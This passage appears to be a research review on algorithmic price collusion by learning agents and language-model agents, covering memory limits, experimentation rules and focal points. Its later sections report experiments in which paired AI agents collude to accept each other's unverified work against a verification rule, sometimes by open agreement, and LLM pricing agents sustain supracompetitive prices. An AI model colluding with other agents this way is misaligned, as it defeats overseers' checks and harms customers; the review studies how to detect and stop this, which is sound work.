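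A simpler explanation for the second result is that a strategy that depends only on the agent's own last price cannot respond to the rival once learning has stopped. The agent sets the same prices whoever it meets, so changing the rival makes little difference. It also cannot punish a price cut, so a rival that was still learning could undercut it freely. Consistent with this, profits were lower when the agents continued to learn. The experiment therefore shows that high prices can survive a severe limit on observation, but it does not show that a threat of retaliation can. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) also found no evidence of credible threats between separately trained pricing strategies, and suggests that realistic collusion may not rely on them.

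### When the rival's current price is the state

Limiting agents to the payoff-relevant state did not guarantee competition in Maskin and Tirole's market, where firms take turns setting prices. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2021) tested Q-learners in that market. Each agent's state is its rival's current price, so with seven possible prices its Q-table has only 49 entries. Because each price lasts two rounds, the update includes two rounds of profit plus the estimated value of the next state.

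When the agents had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a stable high price and responded to undercutting with price wars. With more prices, they increasingly priced in Edgeworth cycles, in which they gradually undercut each other and then suddenly raised prices. These cycles were usually not equilibria, but they kept average prices above the competitive benchmark. Klein set that benchmark cautiously, at the most competitive price cycle that Maskin and Tirole identify. With seven prices, that cycle already yields about half the monopoly profit.

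In Maskin and Tirole's model, firms randomise to decide who ends a price war. Klein's agents cannot learn to randomise but still reached collusive outcomes. His results also weaken the case for restricting agents to fewer prices. Allowing only two prices can rule out collusion in this kind of market, but a modest reduction may instead help agents coordinate on a stable price.

### Faster learners and longer memories

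The main objection to all these simulations is that the agents learn too slowly. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, learning took 850,000 rounds, or about 19 months for agents that reprice every minute. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 rounds away is worth less than 1% as much as the same profit today. *Artificial Collusion* argues on such grounds that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only over timescales too long to matter for the firm's objective, and only if competitors commit to the same algorithm. Grondin and colleagues likewise found it hard to obtain collusive profits for both agents when the two explored at different rates.

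Deep reinforcement learning weakens the objection about speed because it replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement learning agents, unlike Q-learners, begin to raise prices as soon as they are allowed to, and that some runs end in cooperative prices even with limited information.

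A network also makes longer memory practical, whereas a table covering ten rounds of two firms' prices would need more than 10²³ rows. Grondin and colleagues gave neural-network agents this ten-round memory, and the agents converged on collusive prices faster than table-based agents with one round of memory. Part of the improvement may come from the network itself rather than the longer memory. Still, a one-round cap that has little effect on a table-based learner could slow down a more capable one.

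Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study a different kind of learner. Their agents form beliefs about each other's strategies, test them against noisy public signals, and try new beliefs more often when they expect low profits. Wang and Wu prove that in the long run these agents settle on outcomes that make the lowest-earning agent's expected profit as high as possible. Remembering one more signal can never reduce that profit, because agents can follow any shorter-memory strategy by ignoring the oldest signal. If the agents are patient enough, remember enough and receive accurate enough signals, they always end up earning more than the competitive profit.

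The proof allows the agents as much data as they need to test their beliefs, so it doesn't account for how much harder it is to learn with a longer memory. In its market example, the agents also receive a noisy signal of each firm's output, not just of the total. Possnig (2023), as summarised by Chica and colleagues, studies another family of learners that choose how much to produce. These learners reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability when they observe more than the last market price. The Q-learners studied by Calzolari and colleagues colluded using only the last price.

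## Learning agents with no memory of past play

Players with no memory cannot sustain the high price in the duopoly, because nobody can punish a price cut they don't remember. That proof assumes players who know the game and choose the best strategy for it. Learning agents have to estimate what each price is worth, and in simulations they have often charged high prices even though they could neither see nor recall what their rivals did. Waltman and Kaymak reported this in 2008 for Q-learners that chose how much to produce. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2026) lists later examples from auctions and securities markets.

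Memoryless learners like these cannot make today's price depend on what happened yesterday, but their value estimates still carry traces of past play.

### How two sets of estimates stay in step

A memoryless Q-learner applies the usual update to a single-row table with one entry per price. Each round, it updates only the entry for the price it charged.

Suppose both firms in the duopoly have priced high for a long time and δ is 0.9. Each agent's entry for the high price is then 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If its entry for the low price is below 100 and it has stopped experimenting, it will keep pricing high forever. Xu and Zhao prove that two such learners that don't experiment can get stuck at any price they both charge.

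Experiments ought to free them, since undercutting earns 14 instead of 10. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain why this can fail. The duopoly shows the mechanism in three rounds. Let the learning rate α be 0.1, and let both agents start with entries of 100 for the high price and 99.60 for the low one. Agent A then tries the low price once:

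| Round | A's price | B's price | A's entries afterwards (high, low) | B's entries afterwards (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low (experiment) | high | 100, 100.04 | 99.20, 99.60 |
| 2 | low | low | 100, 99.54 | 99.20, 99.10 |
| 3 | high | high | 100, 99.54 | 99.21, 99.10 |

In round 1, A earns 14 and its low-price entry rises to 0.9 × 99.60 + 0.1 × (14 + 0.9 × 100) = 100.04. B earns 2, so its high-price entry falls below its low-price entry. Both agents now prefer the low price. But when both charge it, they earn 5 each, so their low-price entries fall and both go back to the high price.

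A's entry for the high price stays at 100, which is what that price earns when both firms charge it, because A never charged it while B was charging the low price. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the agents' estimates spontaneous coupling. An observer would see an undercut, a one-round price war and a return to the old price, although neither agent can remember the undercut and neither is trying to deter another.

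More experimentation would give each agent a better estimate of what it earns when the two prices differ. In a continuous-time approximation with agents that start identical, Banchio and Mantegazza find a rate of experimentation above which the agents always end up competing. For the duopoly, their method gives a threshold of about 36%, so each agent would have to pick its price at random in more than a third of rounds. With random choices in 10% of rounds, the agents can settle into a pattern where both prefer the high price about 95% of the time. The threshold is higher when undercutting gains little. In one of their games, defecting against a cooperator raises a player's payoff only from 3.6 to 3.8, and the threshold is two thirds.

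### Randomness in the choice of price

Coupling can occur without Q-learning's discounted estimates of the future. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) study bandit algorithms, which track the average profit each option has earned. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma without knowing they have an opponent.

In the duopoly, let m_H be the share of an agent's high-price rounds in which its rival also priced high, and m_L the share of its low-price rounds in which its rival also priced low. The high price has then earned 2 + 8m_H on average and the low price 14 − 9m_L, so the high price looks better when

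8m_H + 9m_L > 12.

If the two agents' prices are unrelated, m_L equals 1 − m_H. The left side is then 9 − m_H, which can never reach 12. The agents can only come to prefer the high price if they match each other more often than chance would produce. If the two shares are equal, each has to exceed 71%. Douglas and colleagues call this matching synchronicity, and it depends on how each algorithm chooses its price:

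| Algorithm | How it chooses | Do two copies learn to prefer the high price? |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, constant rate | Picks the best average so far, but a random price in a fixed share of rounds | Never, in the long run |
| Epsilon-greedy, fading rate | The same, but random choices become rarer over time | Sometimes |
| Explore-then-commit | Picks at random for a set number of rounds, then keeps the better price for good | Sometimes |
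| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Picks the best average after adding a bonus for rarely tried prices | Always, if the copies are identical |

UCB involves no randomness, so two identical copies with the same history always choose the same price. Each therefore compares a payoff of 10 with a payoff of 5 and never learns that undercutting would earn 14. When Douglas and colleagues gave the two agents different exploration bonuses, 41.3% of 73,000 simulated games with varied payoffs still ended in collusion. When one agent started up to 99 rounds before the other, the figure was 37.7%.

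With explore-then-commit, a longer trial period makes it less likely that both agents settle on high prices. If the trial lasts a single round, there is a 25% chance that both agents price high in it and then do so permanently. For a 50-round trial, the approximation that Douglas and colleagues derive gives a chance of about 1.5% in the duopoly.

Extra experimentation has a different effect when it fades gradually, because the agents then spend much of the early period pricing low together, which makes the low price look less profitable. In the duopoly, each firm earns 10 when both price high, 5 when both price low and 2 when it is undercut. By a rule of thumb from the same work, agents whose experiments fade slowly tend to collude if the gap between the profit when both price low and the profit from being undercut is less than a quarter of the gap between the profit when both price high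 and the profit from being undercut. Here the ratio is (5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 3/8, so the agents would probably compete. If a price war left each firm with 3 instead of 5, the ratio would be 1/8 and they would probably collude.

The "never" in the table is also proven only for agents that never stop choosing at random and whose choice probabilities eventually settle down. Douglas and colleagues construct a random algorithm to which the proof does not apply. Firms also have a reason to avoid constant experimentation, since it keeps costing them money after they have learned which price works best.

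Using different algorithms seems to be an easier safeguard. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, simulated several bandit algorithms in standard pricing markets. They found persistently high prices only when every seller used the same version of UCB. Prices quickly became competitive when sellers used different algorithms, and the effect of UCB was much weaker with more than three sellers. But sellers who buy pricing software from the same vendor may well use identical algorithms.

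### A competitive outcome that may take too long

Xu and Zhao show that memoryless Q-learners eventually compete if they keep experimenting. Their result covers the prisoner's dilemma and markets where the cheaper firm wins. As experiments become rarer, the long-run share of time the agents spend away from the competitive outcome falls to zero. This happens because a single experiment is enough to start the agents moving away from any collusive outcome, but they leave the competitive outcome only if two experiments happen at nearly the same time.

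A single experiment rarely brings prices all the way down, however. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, two firms choose from 100 prices between 0.1 and 1, and customers buy from the cheaper firm. If both charge 0.8, each earns 0.4, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the entry for 0.8 is 4. A firm that tries 0.1 wins every customer but earns only 0.1. But the update moves the entry for 0.1 towards 0.1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7, because it is calculated as if the firm will return to its best price afterwards. If both firms charged 0.1 permanently, that price would be worth only 0.5.

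Inflated entries like this one interrupt the move towards competition. The firms undercut each other until they reach a low price that earns much less than its entry indicates, and then both jump back to higher prices. The result looks like an Edgeworth cycle. Each round of undercutting makes some progress, because an agent abandons a price only after its entry has fallen. But later experiments with unprofitable prices can inflate the entries again.

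Xu and Zhao model this as a random walk. The agents are L steps away from the competitive outcome, and in each unit of time they take a step towards it with probability p or a step away with probability q. When L is large, the average time to arrive is roughly

- L/(p − q) if p is larger than q;
- q/(q − p)² × (q/p)^L if q is larger than p.

The time therefore grows in proportion to L in the first case and exponentially with L in the second. Fitting the model to the simulations gives L ≈ 0.116 × [α(1−δ)]^−1.56, p ≈ 0.037 + 0.347αδ and q ≈ 0.031 + 0.609αδ. A higher discount factor makes the walk longer and steps in the wrong direction more likely, so the time grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises.

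With a learning rate α of 0.1, these fitted values give the rough times below. The unit is the average gap between one agent's experiments. The last column assumes that agents reprice every minute and experiment once in 1,000 rounds.

| Discount factor | Steps to the competitive outcome | Average time in gaps between experiments | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 2,700 | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 37 | 600,000 | 1,100 years |
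| 0.9 | 155 | about 10¹⁸ | over a trillion years |

The simulated times vary just as widely. When both agents experimented at random, the median across all combinations of learning parameters was 1,700 gaps and the longest recorded time was 6.1 billion. In 7% of the combinations, the agents had not reached the competitive price when the researchers stopped the runs. When at least one agent avoided experimenting with unprofitable prices, or did not experiment at all, no combination took more than about 140,000 gaps.

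This suggests letting only one agent experiment at a time. Work by Lambin, which Xu and Zhao cite, supports this by finding that an established firm that has finished experimenting and a newcomer that is still experimenting end up at the competitive price. A designer could also lower the discount factor. In markets like the duopoly, where today's price has no effect on tomorrow's profits, a memoryless agent loses nothing if its discount factor is zero, but it can still get stuck if it stops experimenting too early. The learning rate is a less reliable control because, at a discount factor of 0.75, lowering the rate first lengthens the time, then shortens it sharply and finally lengthens it again.

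Xu and Zhao disagree with Banchio and Mantegazza about how experimentation affects cooperation. When they cut the share of random choices in a prisoner's dilemma from 10% to 0.001%, players cooperated less at moderate payoffs, whereas the continuous-time theory predicts more cooperation. But they also ran the players with the lower rate 10,000 times longer, so that both groups made about the same number of random choices. A random choice seems to reduce cooperation more when its effects die out before the next one, but when random choices are rare, the reduction takes much longer.

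The long-run result requires agents to keep trying every price at comparable rates. Many learners instead try a price less often the worse it looks. Boltzmann exploration is a common rule of this type, and Xu and Zhao exclude it. They cite Dolgopolov's proof that mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be the stable outcome under this rule.

### Learning rules that find the competitive price

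The trouble in the three-round run was that A updated only the price it charged. Under synchronous updating, an agent updates every entry after each round, using what each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. In the duopoly, the low price would have earned 4 more than the high price if the rival priced high, and 3 more if it priced low. The discounted future value is the same in both updates, so the gap between the two entries follows

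new gap = (1 − α) × old gap + α × (3 or 4),

where the gap is the low-price entry minus the high-price entry. Whatever the gap is at first, it becomes positive and stays so. Even if the high-price entry starts 50 points ahead, the agent switches to the low price within 25 rounds when α is 0.1 and its rival prices high throughout. If the rival prices low throughout, the switch takes 28 rounds.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners that update all actions at the same rate learn the dominant strategy, if there is one, whatever algorithm their opponents use. In the markets that Xu and Zhao study, two such agents reach the competitive outcome from any starting point without experimenting. Neither result settles what happens in games with several equilibria. Xu and Zhao mention that Decarolis and colleagues simulated an auction with three unequal bidders and found that synchronous updating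 made bidding less competitive.

An agent can update this way only if it knows its rival's price, or at least what its own other prices would have earned. Hiding rivals' prices can therefore remove both the means of punishment and the information that would have led a memoryless learner to compete. A platform could avoid this loss of information by calculating what each agent's other prices would have earned and sending the results only to that agent. The agent might infer its rival's price from them, but if it has no memory, it cannot use that price to retaliate later.

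No-regret algorithms offer a more general guarantee. An agent's regret is the average amount per round by which its profit falls short of what the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. An algorithm has no regret if this shortfall shrinks to zero over time, whatever the rivals do. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews a standard example called exponential weights, which chooses prices at random and favours those that would have earned more so far. With k prices, profits between 0 and h, and n rounds, its expected regret is at most

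2h√(ln k / n).

In the duopoly, h is 14 and k is 2, so after 10,000 rounds the expected regret is at most 0.23. Each round at the high price earns the agent at least 3 less than the low price would. On average, it can therefore choose the high price in at most about 8% of those rounds, or about 0.8% if it plays a million rounds. No deterministic algorithm can offer such a guarantee, because an opponent that predicts its choices can make each of them a bad one.

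The same guarantee is weaker in markets with many prices, where the best price usually depends on what the rival charges. Bichler and colleagues show that when the cheapest seller takes the whole market, agents without regret could in principle settle on patterns that include clearly inferior prices. They also prove that a subclass of these algorithms, which almost never choose a price whose average profit is clearly below another's, reaches the competitive price or one next to it in standard pricing models. Exp3, an algorithm in this subclass, only needs to observe the profit from the price it charged.

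A stricter standard is no *swap* regret, which means that an agent could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another in every round where it charged that price. A rival that understands an ordinary no-regret algorithm can sometimes exploit it to earn more than it could by committing to a fixed strategy against an agent that replies optimally. Learners with no swap regret prevent this extra gain. High prices are still possible, because in some markets a firm profits by committing to a high price, and its rival's best reply is to charge a fairly high price too.

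Hartline describes a way to test for swap regret from an agent's data, without access to its source code. The test can miss collusion when the auditor doesn't know the firm's costs, because a collusive price may look like the competitive price of a firm with higher costs.

### Whether this is collusion

How people define collusion affects which remedy they choose. The legal scholar and economist Joseph Harrington, whom Bichler and colleagues quote, defines it as the use of strategies that reward firms for keeping prices high and punish them for deviating. Memoryless learners have no such strategies. Bichler and colleagues themselves use the term for any persistently high prices that learning algorithms produce without being designed to, reasoning that high prices are what harms consumers. Banchio and Mantegazza also call coupling a form of collusion. Douglas and colleagues use the term "naive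 collusion" but stress that they do not mean the anticompetitive kind. Hartline prefers to ask whether each seller's behaviour is competitive.

If collusion means coordination that benefits the agents at others' expense, coupled learners qualify, since their prices move together and customers pay more. Agents that have got stuck at a high price are harder to classify, because neither responds to the other. Customers pay the same in both cases. Shortening memory or hiding rivals' prices can remove a threat of punishment, but it doesn't help with agents that already lack memory and cannot see those prices. Those agents need a different learning rule, better feedback or better-timed experiments. For the same reason, Douglas and colleagues warn that legal bans on using rivals' prices will not prevent every case.

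In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that broad bans on implicit information exchange could be counterproductive. They prove that, in some games, agents with no swap regret inevitably come to rely on useful information about each other that arises from their play. A rule against all such information would therefore exclude some of the algorithms that regulators should want. The proof uses games built for the purpose, so it counts against a blanket ban but doesn't show that hiding prices would do harm in any particular market.

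To check whether agents are punishing each other, an overseer can freeze their value estimates and then force one of them to cut its price. A memoryless learner will keep charging the same price, whereas an agent that has learned to punish price cuts will respond. If the agents keep learning during the test, coupling can produce the same price war as a real threat would, as it did in the three-round run.

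## Language-model agents whose memory is cut

A language-model agent usually has no value estimates for an overseer to freeze. The model's weights, which training sets, stay the same while the agent works, and each call to the model starts afresh from the text in its prompt. An operator who deletes the right text can therefore make the agent forget its counterparts completely, whereas a Q-learner keeps traces of past play in its table. The difficulty is finding all of that text, because it can reach the prompt from several places:

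- the transcript of earlier rounds, with their messages, actions and rewards
- notes that the agent wrote for itself, such as plans or reflections
- stored records, such as a database of old conversations that the agent can search
- public records, such as posted prices or a list of recent trades, which the agent can read again at any time

Clearing one of these may leave the same information in another. Public records are the hardest to clear, because other people in the market usually rely on them.

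### Price histories and private notes

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language-model agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learners. In each period, an agent's prompt contained both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it wrote in the previous period. The agents didn't know the demand formula and could influence each other only through their prices. The researchers also made sure that nobody trained the model on the agents' queries, since the weights would then also have retained memory.

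Two GPT-4 agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 periods, whereas the Q-learners had needed hundreds of thousands. The size of the increase depended on the wording of the prompt. With a first prompt that emphasized long-run profit, the pair earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When told instead that a firm usually sells more by pricing below its competitor, they set an average price of 1.69, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents given the first prompt set an average price of 1.79.

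Different models with the same memory can set different prices. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) kept the design but replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

To test whether the notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. They also erased its insights, in case they contradicted the planted sentence. Over 3,024 trials, the agent's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, or about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Planted sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount, so erasing the insights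 does not alone explain the rise.

The effect is small, but it comes from one sentence and covers only the next price. It does not show where prices would settle if an operator deleted the notes every period. The agents would still have the price history, and they seem to respond to it. With the first prompt, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's price in the next period was about 1 cent lower, and part of that cut carried over into later periods. This looks like mild punishment, although the researchers estimated it from ordinary play, not from price cuts they forced.

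Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, altered the same kind of agent one feature at a time, using Gemini 3 Flash and five runs for each version. On their scale, 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price:

| What both agents receive | Price on the scale |
|---|---|
| Full history, including the rival's prices | About 1 |
| A short stretch of the same history | No lower |
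| Full history without the rival's prices | Roughly half as high |
| A summary of results at each price | Roughly half as high |
| A summary, without the rival's prices | Lower still |
| The same, with a new pricing plan only every 50 periods | 0.13 |

A short history may have made no difference because one round of history can be enough for coordination, as in the theory. The agents also kept their notes, so they could keep a record of older events.

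The summary worked better, probably because it removes most of the order of events, and so the evidence that a price cut led to a price war. For each price, it lists how often the agent charged it and what the agent sold and earned on average, which the agent can still use to look for a profitable price. When they saw full histories and their rival's prices, the agents discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes, compared with 3–6% when they saw summaries and no rival prices. Results varied widely between runs of the same version, so "roughly half" is only a rough estimate.

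Limiting one of the two agents was much less effective. In a market for identical products, where cost was 0.10 and buyers would pay up to 0.36, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that had the full history with one that had only summaries. The market price ended up at 0.356 when both could see their rival's price. When the agent with summaries could not, the price averaged 0.26, still more than twice the highest competitive price of 0.126. Because its rival kept returning to high prices, that agent could tell from its own sales that they were still profitable. Each of these results comes from a single run.

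### When a shorter history helps agents cooperate

Cutting a long history to a short one can make cooperation more stable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested seven openly available models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Two or three copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and each copy saw between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. In these cases the agents tended to defect when they saw no history and typically cooperated most with five rounds or fewer. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with two rounds of history and 21% of the time with 80.

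The decline came from what the history contained. When the researchers kept the prompt the same length but replaced the real record with an invented one of cooperative play, much of the cooperation returned. Their explanation is that a stray defection provokes retaliation, and both stay in view for many rounds. Grim trigger has the same weakness, whereas a short window lets the agents forget both moves.

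If pricing agents behave the same way, a memory cap could make high prices last longer. The evidence is indirect, because none of the four games is a market and the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. In the other 10 combinations, the agents cooperated at least 95% of the time at every history length.

### Two agents that check each other's work

The fullest test of a memory wipe concerns a different kind of misconduct. Cahyono used a task designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in which two agents called Alice and Bob work through a series of episodes. In each episode:

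1. Each agent tests a short computer program and records whether it has a bug.
2. The two exchange evidence in two rounds of messages of at most 200 characters each.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Each learns its reward and writes a private reflection.

The rules allow an agent to accept the other's answer only on the basis of the other's complete work log. These logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit into the messages, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. But an agent earns 10 points for correctly judging whether the other's answer is right, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting. According to Cahyono, Shi and colleagues found that both agents came to accept unverified work in 94% of runs across 10 models. Sometimes the agents openly agreed to do this, and sometimes one of them quietly relaxed the rule first.

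Unlike in the pricing duopoly, each verdict earns its points whatever the other agent decides, so neither agent has to threaten the other to keep the arrangement going. The experiment therefore tests whether memory preserves a shared habit, and provides little evidence about whether memory makes punishment possible. Cahyono thinks that accepting a summary is a reasonable adaptation to a rule nobody can follow, and that the problem is what happens after the reward for accepting it is gone.

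Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted in the same episode twice, and then saved their history. Each saved history could be resumed many times with one thing changed, which allows a direct comparison between the versions. The study covers GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with 15 histories for each, and 1,325 runs in all. The table gives the share of later episodes, usually five per run, in which both agents accepted unverified work:

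| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward continues, with a 10-point penalty and an audit message for each violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops silently | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Silent stop, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Silent stop, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
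| Silent stop, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Silent stop, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |

Stopping the reward changed little, even when the agents knew it had stopped. When the protocol required it to reject, one DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

Wiping the whole memory ended the collusion in every history, and the agents then behaved like pairs that had never received a reward. Deleting only one part of the memory left some collusion in eight of the nine cases. The exception was GPT-6-Luna, which stopped colluding when its past messages were deleted. Deleting that model's reflections and verdict reasons together also nearly ended its collusion, leaving it at 3%. DeepSeek agents behaved almost the same after losing any one part.

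Deleting messages also seems less effective when agents have openly agreed to collude. After Cahyono deleted the past messages of Gemini pairs, those that had made an open agreement still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes, while those that had drifted into collusion did so in 11 of 50. The pairs with an agreement had probably restated it elsewhere, such as in the reasons for their verdicts, so deleting only the conversation in which agents made an agreement may leave it in place.

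When Cahyono cut the histories off before the first joint acceptance and changed the rule to permit summaries, 88 of the agents' first 90 verdicts were acceptances. The agents had mostly rejected until then, so they were not just copying their own past behaviour. GPT-6-Luna's misconduct was quite narrow. In a further test, none of its colluding agents lied to an auditor to protect a partner, and in only 2 of 27 episodes did they accept work that the partner had admitted might be wrong.

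### How long a wipe lasts

The 0% figures for a full wipe come from pairs whose reward had stopped. When Cahyono wiped both agents but kept the reward in place, the agents colluded again within five episodes in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs, 4 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. The DeepSeek pairs had needed only about three episodes to accept each other's work twice. A designer relying on wipes would have to repeat them about that often, and each wipe would also delete anything useful the agents had learned.

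Removing the cause worked better. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now get through and then planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 episodes when the pair had been colluding, and in none when its memory had been wiped.

A sliding window is a milder alternative to a wipe, since the agents always keep their most recent episodes. Cahyono tried this in a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories after a silent stop:

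| Episodes the agents remember | Collusive episodes, 1–5 after the stop | Collusive episodes, 6–10 after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Last two | 0 of 25 | Not run |
| Last five | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| All | 18 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

With a five-episode window, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Remembering episodes of unrewarded collusion did not keep the agents colluding. Under a pricing rule such as win-stay, lose-shift, by contrast, each round at the high price gives both firms a reason to choose it again. This may be why a short window reduced collusion here but made no difference to the pricing agents that Bichler and colleagues studied. The pilot tested only one model, after the reward had stopped, so it doesn't show what a window would do while misconduct is still rewarded.

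The main results also come from a single kind of task, and from pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Slower pairs might have stopped more easily. When the task was database searches instead of program tests, five GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped without notice and in none after a memory wipe, similar to the original results. But telling them that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% on the original task. All these agents kept their full transcripts in the prompt, and Cahyono notes that agents with summarised or searchable memory may behave differently.

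### Replacing one of the partners

An operator who catches two agents colluding might replace just one of them. Cahyono did this by wiping one agent's memory and leaving its partner's intact. The wiped agent kept its name, and neither agent was told about the change.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stopped: unverified work accepted by the remaining agent | 73% | 99% | 56% |
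| Reward stopped: unverified work accepted by the newcomer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues: runs that colluded again within five episodes | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| The same, with both agents replaced | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Without the reward, the newcomer followed the rule and the pair never colluded, but the remaining agent kept breaking it alone. With the reward, the newcomer soon learned that accepting was rewarded. Because its partner was often already accepting, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini pairs returned to collusion faster than two new agents began colluding. Collusion also formed again in 69 of the 90 runs in which the newcomer was built on a different model.

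When Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new, they accepted unverified work exactly as often as before, and none mentioned the change in the reasons for their verdicts. Eschenbaum and colleagues had found the opposite for Q-learners, whose strategies were fitted to one partner's particular moves. Cahyono's agents had learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence from any partner. Hiding identities or changing partners would probably do little against a habit this general.

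### Wiped agents in markets

Cahyono also ran two small market pilots with GPT-6-Luna. One used the simulated metals exchange from *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), where each seller's prompt has a section for its own memory. Five sellers could talk to one another, and a chief executive pressed them to raise margins. After 20 simulated hours, Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories and messages and removed the pressure. The sellers read the public record of trades and went on offering to sell at the last price for the remaining 10 hours.

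The trade record replaced the deleted memory, much as a price still on display does when firms take turns. This is weak evidence that collusion can survive a memory wipe, because only one of the five sessions was trading clearly above the competitive price of $90, at about $97. Each seller could also sell only one unit per hour, and each buyer bought only one, so no seller could gain by undercutting and nothing was pushing the price down.

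The other pilot used the duopoly and the profit-focused prompt from Fish and colleagues. Cahyono counted a period as collusive if both prices lay between the midpoint of the competitive and monopoly prices and 20% above the monopoly price. Three of five markets reached this range repeatedly within 30 periods. Over the next 10 periods in each of those three markets, 30 in total, all 30 were collusive if both firms kept their memory, 9 if one firm lost it, and 1 if both did.

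A wipe looks very effective on that measure because prices rose out of the range. The fresh firms opened near the price ceiling mentioned in their prompt, which was above the monopoly price. Cahyono concludes that neither pilot was a usable test, because fresh agents in these markets had no competitive behaviour to return to. A wipe restored good conduct in the checking task because fresh agents there began by following the rule, whereas in the duopoly both copies of the model already tended to start with high prices.

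## Coordination that needs neither memory nor observation

In Cahyono's duopoly, two agents whose memory had just been wiped both opened with high prices, although they had no past to respond to and could not see each other's prices. Agents can match each other like this because the same option stands out to all of them, because each expects a similar agent to choose as it does, or because each can read the other's program. Limiting what agents know about past play does not prevent any of these.

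### Options that stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot talk to each other often coordinate on an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. His best-known problem is where to meet a friend you have lost in New York. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler one, in which two players each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random guesses match 1% of the time, but people favour 1, 50 and 100. If 30% of people named each of those, two strangers would match at least 27% of the time.

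Firms could divide a market in the same way. Suppose two firms each choose one of two towns to serve. A firm alone in a town earns 6, and two firms in the same town earn 1 each. If they choose at random, they average 3.5 each. If each serves the town nearer its own head office, both earn 6 and each town has a monopoly. A firm that switched towns would earn only 1, so each stays in its own town without being threatened, and neither needs to remember or see anything the other did.

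A focal point cannot sustain the high price in a single round of the duopoly example, because a firm that expects its rival to price high does better by pricing low. It only helps agents choose among outcomes where no agent gains by changing only its own action. Markets that agents can divide among themselves often have several such outcomes, and so do repeated games.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that focal points usually depend on labels that mean something to everyone involved. A designer could therefore shuffle the order of options separately for each agent, or give each agent different names for them. This would not help with the two towns if the firms must know where the towns are in order to serve them.

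### How often language models match

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked the model to pick an option, guess what a partner would pick, or choose the same option as a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

The researchers scored the answers by the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The average scores for two model families were:

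| Instruction | Experiment | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an option | Amsterdam | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Pick an option | Nottingham | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Match your partner | Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Match your partner | Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

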